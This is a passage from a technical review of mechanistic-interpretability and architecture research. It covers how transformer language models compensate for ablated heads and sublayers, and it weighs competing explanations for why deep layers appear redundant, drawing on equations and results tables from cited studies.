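Across all the prompts, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while the last layers had few components after them to compensate. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later components restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after early layers were removed, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from feed-forward sublayers that subtracted less.

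This is good evidence for self-repair because the researchers measured changes in later components directly, rather than inferring them from stable accuracy. But it covers only one model and one kind of prompt, and measures only the leading word's score, so it is unclear whether layer 20 also replaced other information that layer 18 normally supplies. The model was trained without dropout, so the result also shows that self-repair can develop without it.

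### Repair through normalisation

Rushing and Nanda tested smaller removals on more varied text. They applied resample ablation to individual attention heads in models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, using passages from The Pile, a large collection of training text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution to the correct next token was highest. The models partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers.

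Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair. In this model, attention and the feed-forward sublayer of the same layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the last attention heads. It can restore some of the score because removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges what remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal and $s$ is the original score, then

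$$\Delta s_{\text{total}} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)s + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta s_{\text{direct}}.$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling increases the remaining contributions by 0.29, so removing the head lowers the score by only 0.21, even though no later component has replaced the head's contribution.

The choice of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation could even raise the correct token's score when the head had been contributing to that score. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation scale fixed.

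Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They calculated a percentage for each token and capped it between 0 and 100, because some values were too extreme to average. Capping can inflate the estimate. If the true percentages were −20 and 20, their average would be 0, but the capped average would be 10. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

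They traced another part of the repair to feed-forward neurons that oppose a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. A few neurons sometimes accounted for a large share. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so the top few don't explain the whole response.

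The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes later changes restored more than the head had contributed, so removing it improved the prediction. An average repair of 50% could leave accuracy unchanged if every token recovers half of what it lost, but could lower it if half the tokens recover fully and the rest not at all.

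### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that an ablation changes the signal later components receive but not how they respond to it, so nothing switches on when a component fails.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activity in steps from its value on the original statement towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They describe the position by a number $\lambda$, which is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value. For a later component $r$, the contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

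$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it supports the verdict more when the signal is weaker. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three positions also predicted the contributions at positions in between fairly well. If a backup switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

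This gives another reason to be careful with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the activity to 0 moves it beyond the value for the false statement, to $\lambda = -2$. Zero ablation would then push the model towards the wrong answer instead of just removing the evidence.

The relationship is linear only within the range of activity that the two statements produce, and all four models performed the same one-word task. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the later components by whether their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, but reversing a signal need not, so this result doesn't contradict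 Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

The best-known backup heads may fit the same account. GPT-2 small has three main heads that copy the right name in sentences such as the one about Mary and John, and eight known backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads, and the right name's margin over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups were already contributing 0.57 directly before the removal, and this rose to 1.68 afterwards. A line with a negative slope could pass through both values. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same model, and the seven that followed their straight-line rule were all counterweights.

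Either way, later components restore part of the lost score, which is enough to count as self-repair. To confirm that the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Holding a component at its original output preserves its original contribution and blocks only its response to the removal, so the test separates self-repair from work that another component was already doing.

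### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used this test on the same kind of name-completion task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to cause a similar direct loss in each model. They then repeated the removal while fixing the original outputs of the main backup heads and of two heads that normally suppress the right name.

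| Model | Direct loss | Observed loss | Observed loss with later heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The negative loss means that the smaller model slightly overcorrected. Blocking the later heads' response brought back nearly all the damage, so the smaller model's apparent robustness came mostly from self-repair. In the larger model, most of the loss reached the output even when the later heads could respond, and blocking their response increased it.

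Part of the difference comes from suppression. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the suppressing heads lowered the right name's margin by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The smaller model therefore had much more suppression to release when the retrieval heads failed. Repair declined with size, though not perfectly steadily, and the evidence comes from template sentences. Still, the decline is a reason not to assume that a large model will tolerate a removal because a smaller one does.

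### Supervision at every layer

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to make ablation effects easier to see by changing how a model trains. Standard training measures the error only in the final prediction. Kerce also applied the final classifier after every earlier layer and added a penalty for the error there. If $\mathcal{L}_l$ is the prediction loss at layer $l$, counting the $L$ layers from zero, the training loss is

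$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{L-1} + 0.1 \sum_{l=0}^{L-2} \frac{l+1}{L}\,\mathcal{L}_l.$$

The aim was to make each layer improve the prediction itself, rather than leave the work to later layers. Kerce trained two models on school-level instructional text, each with six layers of six heads. Both had the same unusual architecture, which keeps each token's identity in a separate, unchanging stream, but only one had the extra losses. Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

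| Task | Test cases | With supervision at every layer | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a word's capitalisation | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Choose a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

The ratio of 23 is the least reliable, because its denominator is close to zero and the confidence intervals for both effects include zero. The capitalisation result is based on eight cases, and a chart in the same paper shows effects of −2.7% and −0.7% for it, a ratio of about four. The difference in spread is more convincing. Across the 50 pronoun sentences, the effects had a standard deviation of 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the control.

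Kerce attributes the control's small effects to the Hydra effect, but the removed heads were in the last layer. No attention layer came after them, so at most that layer's feed-forward sublayer and the final normalisation could respond. The control's heads may instead have shared their work with other heads or done less of it before the removal. The control was also not robust to every removal. Removing the pair tested for capitalisation lowered its accuracy on gender by 3.3%, more than removing either pair did in the supervised model. The experiment suggests that the training objective can change how strongly ablations affect small models, but without measurements of direct effects it can't show that the extra losses reduced self-repair.

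### Word senses: damage that fades with depth

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied ambiguous nouns in phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured the distance between the noun's two vectors at each layer and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. In the intact Pythia-410M, the distance at the best layer explained 52% of the variation in the ratings.

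They then zeroed the query and key weights of six heads in the first six of the model's 24 layers. These heads had consistently attended to the word that settles the meaning. After this change, a head can no longer weight tokens by their content, but it still adds a vector to the residual stream. As a control, they altered other heads in the same layers.

Altering the chosen heads did more damage than altering the controls, mainly in the first twelve layers. By the final layers of the fully trained model, altering chosen heads and altering controls had indistinguishable effects. In Pythia-14M, which has a sixteenth as many heads, altering two heads did roughly 30 times as much damage.

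Later heads in the larger model may have supplied the missing information, either because they always did or because they changed after the early heads failed. Rivière and Trott suggest that the heads' functions overlap, but they didn't measure how later heads changed. Holding the later heads at their original outputs would help decide between these explanations. If the damage then lasted to the final layers, self-repair had been compensating for it. If the damage still faded, the later heads were probably already supplying enough of the missing information.

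The smaller effect in the larger model doesn't conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that repair weakens with size. Removing six of 384 heads takes out a much smaller share than removing two of 24, whereas Gupta and colleagues matched the amount of direct damage between models.

### How to read a flat curve

If the curve stays flat as an experimenter removes attention from one layer at a time, the layers could be idle, they could share work, or the model could be repairing itself. There is also no simple way to correct for self-repair. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the observed loss in the middle layers was about 30% of the direct loss, but dividing every loss by 0.3 would give wrong results wherever the amount of repair differs between heads or prompts.

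Removing components together can reveal some of the contribution that self-repair masks when they are removed separately. Suppose sublayer A adds 2.0 to the answer's score, and a later sublayer B adds 0.6 normally but 2.0 when A is missing. Removing either one alone lowers the score by 0.6, but removing both lowers it by 2.6, more than twice the sum of the separate losses. Gong and colleagues found a similar ratio in GPT-2 small, where removing the main heads and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a ratio of 14 for groups of early components in models trained on two simple algorithmic tasks.

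A large joint loss can result either from self-repair or from two components that were already doing the same job. Holding B at its original output while removing A distinguishes the two. In the example, this raises the loss from 0.6 to 2.0, so B's response had recovered 1.4.

Testing every pair takes many runs, since a model with 32 attention sublayers has 496 pairs. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known set of components and check which of the remaining ones become more important. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every individual measurement on the intact model, so measuring direct effects before the removal isn't enough to find it. In a layer-wise study, this means removing one sublayer and remeasuring the curve for the sublayers above it. The same procedure would work in an image classifier, using the score of the correct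 class instead of a word.

Removing attention from layer $k$ upward partly avoids self-repair, because no later attention remains to compensate. But feed-forward sublayers can still subtract less from the leading answer, and normalisation can enlarge what remains, so the drop in the margin may understate how much the removed attention contributed.

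## Why transformers become redundant in depth

Self-repair helps explain how a model survives the loss of a sublayer, but not why so many late sublayers change the residual stream so little. Researchers have proposed several causes, including the growth of the stream, the gradients that late layers receive in training, heads that attend mostly to the first token, and token vectors that become too similar. They have tested the explanations based on normalisation and gradients by training altered networks. The evidence that heads attending to the first token are a cause is correlational, and the evidence for the explanation based on similar token vectors comes mainly from analysing models rather than altering them.

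### A growing residual stream

Under pre-normalisation, the stream tends to lengthen as sublayers add their outputs to it, so an update of fixed length turns it less and less. If an update has length 1 and is perpendicular to a stream of length $r$, the angle is

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{1}{r}.$$

An update of the same size turns a residual stream of length 2 by about 27 degrees and one of length 20 by about 3 degrees. The cosine score that He and colleagues use to rank sublayers therefore falls from 0.106 to 0.001.

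How fast the stream grows depends on the direction of the updates. Suppose an 80-layer model has 160 sublayers, each adding a vector of length 1, and the stream starts at length 2. The stream grows to $\sqrt{4 + 160} \approx 12.8$ if every update is perpendicular to it, and to 162 if every update points along it. Growth doesn't explain the sharp drop halfway up Llama 3.1 70B, or why the last layer is an exception. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, Tyukin and colleagues found that deeper layers generally change the stream less, but the last layer changes it the most.

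A small change in the residual stream's direction can still affect the answer. The final normalisation divides all contributions equally, so an update of length 1 towards the right answer directly adds the same amount to that answer's score whether it comes from layer 2 or layer 79. The later update has less influence on other sublayers, because fewer of them follow it and they normalise a stream that has grown longer. This growth can therefore explain why late layers have low importance scores and little effect on each other, but it doesn't show that the model can do without them.

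Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that the residual stream in pre-normalised models becomes so large that deep layers do little more than pass it on. Their fix, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input to each sublayer in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, which is a quarter at layer 16 and an eighth at layer 64. Later sublayers then add less, so the stream grows more slowly. Sun and colleagues report better pretraining results with this change. Since both the stream and the late updates are smaller, whether late layers change the stream's direction more depends on how their weights adapt during training.

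### Normalising after the addition

Another way to prevent growth is post-normalisation, the original transformer's design, which normalises the stream after each addition. If $F_l$ is sublayer $l$, counting attention and feed-forward sublayers together, the two designs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pre-normalisation:} \quad & h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)) \\
\text{post-normalisation:} \quad & h_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l + F_l(h_l)).
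\end{aligned}$$

Post-normalisation rescales the residual stream to about the same length after every sublayer, so an update of a given length changes the stream's direction equally at any depth. But each normalisation also shrinks the contributions of earlier sublayers. If the stream and the update are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either, so normalisation divides both by $\sqrt{2}$.

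The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, shrinks in the same way as it passes back through the network. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, calculate that after $L$ sublayers it has fallen by a factor of about $2^{L/2}$. With 64 sublayers, that is more than four billion, so the early layers would hardly learn. Their alternative, KEEL, multiplies the incoming stream by $L$ before the addition:

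$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(L\,h_l + F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))\big).$$

Each step then shrinks the gradient only by a factor of about $L/\sqrt{L^2+1}$, and the product over all $L$ steps approaches 1 as $L$ grows.

Chen and Wei trained KEEL and pre-normalised models with 512 sublayers and 3 billion parameters on the same 250 billion tokens. At the three learning rates they tried, KEEL's average over 14 benchmarks was higher by 1.0, 3.3 and 3.2 points, so the benefit doesn't come only from tolerating a higher learning rate. In a separate comparison, with the learning rate adjusted for each depth, KEEL led by 1.7 points at 64 sublayers, 1.2 at 128, 3.8 at 512 and 3.0 at 1,024.

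Pre-normalised models gained little from depth when the number of parameters stayed the same. One with 512 sublayers averaged 52.3, and one with 128 wider sublayers averaged 52.2. The deeper model did somewhat better on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K (38.1% against 35.3%).

Chen and Wei measured redundancy by removing one layer at a time and recording the increase in perplexity. Removing a shallow layer increased perplexity more in KEEL than in the pre-normalised model, so KEEL's shallow layers were less redundant. The two models had the same training data, so this is causal evidence that normalisation affects redundancy. But it doesn't clearly support the growth account, which predicts redundancy in deep layers rather than shallow ones. With $L = 512$, an update of the same length as the stream turns the stream by only 0.1 degrees at almost every depth, so KEEL doesn't work by making large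 turns.

### Many paths through the network

An older explanation treats a residual network as a collection of shorter networks. Veit and colleagues proposed it in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), which studied image models. If two layers $F_1$ and $F_2$ are linear, then

$$(I + F_2)(I + F_1)\,x = x + F_1 x + F_2 x + F_2 F_1 x.$$

In a two-layer network with skip connections, the output is a sum over four paths, because the input can pass through or skip each layer. With $N$ layers there are $2^N$ paths, and deleting one layer removes half of them. In a 32-layer network, more than two billion paths remain. Without skip connections there is only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

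According to Belrose and colleagues, earlier tests showed that residual networks tolerated the deletion of layers even without being trained for it, while convolutional networks without skip connections didn't. They then repeated the test on transformers. Deleting the first layer was very damaging, but deleting any other layer barely increased perplexity. Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer unusually important.

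The comparison between networks with and without skip connections is good evidence that these connections let a network keep working after a layer is deleted. The ensemble view is less helpful for explaining why the effect of deletion varies with depth, because deleting any layer, including the first, removes the same number of paths. Real layers are also non-linear, so $F_2(x + F_1(x))$ doesn't split neatly into separate paths, and a later layer may depend heavily on an earlier one.

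### Unequal gradients

Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, apply the idea of paths to training. Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream entering layer $l$, counting layers from zero, and let $J_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of layer $k$'s update. In a pre-normalised network with $N$ layers,

$$g_l = g_N + \sum_{k=l}^{N-1} J_k^{\top} g_{k+1}.$$

The first term of the gradient comes straight back along the residual stream, and each of the others comes through one of the layers. The number of terms, which they call the gradient fan-in, falls steadily with depth, from nine for the first layer of an eight-layer model to two for the last. They argue that late layers learn less because their training signal is simpler, regardless of its size.

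Ahmad, Cao and Yun trained a 16-layer language model with about 1.2 billion parameters on 7 billion tokens, adding up the size of each layer's gradients during training. They then removed one layer at a time and measured the increase in perplexity. Removing layers that had received larger gradients tended to increase perplexity more, with a rank correlation of 0.62. In ResNet-50, a residual image network without attention, the correlation was 0.83. It was 0.99 in a language model with extra losses at intermediate layers, but they treat that result only as a consistency check, because those losses act directly on the early layers.

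Two experiments changed the training. In one, the researchers rescaled the gradients to be the same size in every layer. This made the deep layers less important, which suggests that small gradients weren't the cause of the redundancy. They were already an unlikely cause, because common optimisers such as AdamW compensate for gradient size.

The other experiment used an eight-layer model and ran its last four layers two, three, three and five times, respectively, reusing the same weights. This raised the fan-in of those layers from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20. The repeated layers then became more important than the early ones, as the theory predicts. But a layer that runs five times also does more of the model's computation, so removing it should do more damage regardless of the gradients it received. A fairer test would keep the repeated passes but let gradients flow back through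 only one of them. If the late layers remained just as important, fan-in couldn't be the reason.

Counting terms also doesn't show that the terms carry different information, and Ahmad, Cao and Yun leave this open. In a result that fits their account, a transformer whose layers narrow with depth reached similar perplexity to one of uniform width on the same training budget, with 8.6% lower latency. Its late layers seem to have needed less capacity, though the cause could be something other than gradients.

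### Attention to the first token

Attention weights must sum to one, so when no other token is relevant, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The first token is usually the same start marker in every text, and in a decoder it can attend only to itself, so its vector at a given layer is the same for every prompt. A head that gives this token 0.95 of its attention adds nearly the same vector each time, because the other tokens share only the remaining 0.05.

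Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, propose that such heads explain the redundancy of higher layers. They scored each head by the average attention that the first token receives over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{sink score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_{t,0}.$$

They then zeroed one head at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested each model on MMLU. Removing a high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy, while removing a low-scoring one had more varied effects and sometimes lowered it. High-scoring heads were mostly in deeper layers. Llama also had them in early layers, where removing heads occasionally lowered accuracy, so the score is a less reliable sign of redundancy there.

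Removing many of these heads together shows that some of them were useful. With the highest-scoring heads removed at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B's average on eight multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. The other models lost less on GSM8K. Gemma-3-12B, for example, fell from 71.5% to 66.7%.

The paper calls attention sinks a key mechanism behind redundancy, but acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and that it does not formally explain why sinks are concentrated in deep layers. Redundancy could instead cause the sinks. A head with nothing useful to contribute may learn to attend to the first token because this does little harm.

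Changing the softmax would help to separate these explanations. Adding a constant $c$ to its denominator gives

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{c + \sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}},$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the score before the softmax. The weights can now sum to less than one, so a head no longer needs somewhere to put unused attention. If late heads in models trained this way were just as easy to remove, attention to the first token wouldn't be the cause. Sok and colleagues leave this test to future work.

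### Similar tokens and small outputs

In sparse attention, nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens, as when a head attends mostly to the first token. He et al. attribute part of the redundancy to sparse attention, along with over-smoothed token vectors and small attention outputs.

Over-smoothing happens because attention takes averages, which make token vectors more alike. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and each gives 0.75 of its attention to itself and 0.25 to the other. The attention outputs are 2.5 and 7.5, so the gap has halved. The residual stream slows this process because it keeps the original values. After the addition the tokens are at 2.5 and 17.5, and the gap has shrunk only from 2 times their average to 1.5 times. Once all the tokens have nearly the same value vector $v$, it hardly matters where a head attends, since

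$$\sum_i A_{t,i}\,v_i \approx v\sum_i A_{t,i} = v.$$

Tyukin and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting over-smoothing and related problems usually improved performance. This suggests that over-smoothing wastes some of a model's capacity, but improving a model doesn't necessarily make its attention sublayers harder to remove.

Pointing to small outputs describes the redundancy more than it explains it. A low cosine score can come from a small output or from a residual stream with a large norm, so this factor overlaps with the explanation based on the stream's growth.

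### Before and during training

Knowing when redundancy appears can rule out some possible causes. Training cannot explain the redundancy that He and colleagues found in randomly initialised models. In their earlier preprint, they also tracked MAP-Neo-7B, an open language model, using a checkpoint for every 500 billion training tokens. Attention sublayers had lower importance scores than feed-forward sublayers at every stage. The feed-forward scores gradually rose, while the attention scores changed much more slowly.

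In an untrained network, averaging is a more likely cause of redundancy than unequal gradients or attention sinks. An untrained head typically spreads its attention fairly evenly, and the average of 100 unrelated vectors of the same length is only about a tenth as long as each of them. Unequal gradients can't explain redundancy before training begins, and attention sinks probably can't either. *Value Residual Learning For Alleviating Attention Concentration In Transformers* (2024) reports that randomly initialised models show over-smoothing but not the concentration of attention on a few tokens, which develops in training.

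*Learning to Forget Attention* seems to contradict the idea that redundancy is there from the beginning. It trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch and reported that redundancy rose during training:

| Training step | Redundancy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 4.21 |
| 50,000 | 0.67 | 3.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.71 | 3.31 |
| 300,000 | 0.72 | 3.18 |

But this isn't the cosine score that He and colleagues use. If $a$ is the attention output and $\hat{a}$ is a linear probe's prediction of it, *Learning to Forget Attention* defines redundancy as

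$$R = 1 - \frac{\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}.$$

Suppose the stream has length 20 and attention adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 that the probe can't predict at all. The cosine score is about 0.001, so the sublayer looks redundant, but $R$ is 0. Now suppose the stream has length 2 and attention adds a perpendicular vector of length 2 that the probe predicts perfectly. The cosine score is 0.29, so the sublayer looks important, but $R$ is 1.

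Attention can therefore change the residual stream's direction only slightly from the start and still become more predictable during training. The GPT-2 measurements begin at step 10,000, so they don't test the claim about untrained models. Attention sinks might explain part of the rise in predictability, because a head that adds nearly the same vector every time is easy to predict. Tracking the sink scores and $R$ through the same training run would test this.

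$R$ also varies between training runs, since the model trained from scratch finished well below the 0.84 of OpenAI's released GPT-2. Both results come from small models, so the trend could differ in larger ones.

### Whether shallow or deep layers are redundant

Most of these explanations assume that deep layers are the redundant ones. Chen and Wei found the opposite when they removed single layers from four models: their own pre-normalised model, the post-normalised KEEL, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Removing the first layer raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, removing a deeper one did more damage in all four models, so the shallow layers after the first looked redundant and the deep ones important. Post-normalisation can't explain this pattern, because the three pre-normalised models showed it too.

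The low importance scores that He and colleagues found in deep layers don't contradict this, because a layer with a low score can still be important. The shallow layers may also look redundant only because later layers compensate when a single shallow layer is removed.

If so, removing several early layers together should do much more damage. Sok and colleagues provide a relevant comparison. They always kept the first and last layers and removed whole layers starting from either the bottom or the top of the rest. These are the average scores on eight tests:

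| Model | Share removed | Intact | Removed from the bottom | Removed from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 33.4% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 40.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% | 34.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% | 32.3% | 42.6% |

Removing early layers reduced accuracy more than removing late layers in every model. But removing late layers still lowered test accuracy by at least 10 points, so they were at most weakly redundant. These models are much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter ones, and they were evaluated on test accuracy rather than perplexity. Repeating the joint removals on the larger models would show whether their shallow layers can be removed together or only one at a time.

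Chen and Wei's results are harder to reconcile with those of Ahmad, Cao and Yun, because both teams removed single layers from pre-normalised models they had trained themselves and measured perplexity. In Ahmad, Cao and Yun's 16-layer model, layer importance and gradients both tended to fall with depth. The amount of training might explain the difference, since late layers may take longer to become useful, and that model was trained on 7 billion tokens while Chen and Wei's was trained on 250 billion. Removing layers from checkpoints of a single long training run would test this without changing the architecture or the data.
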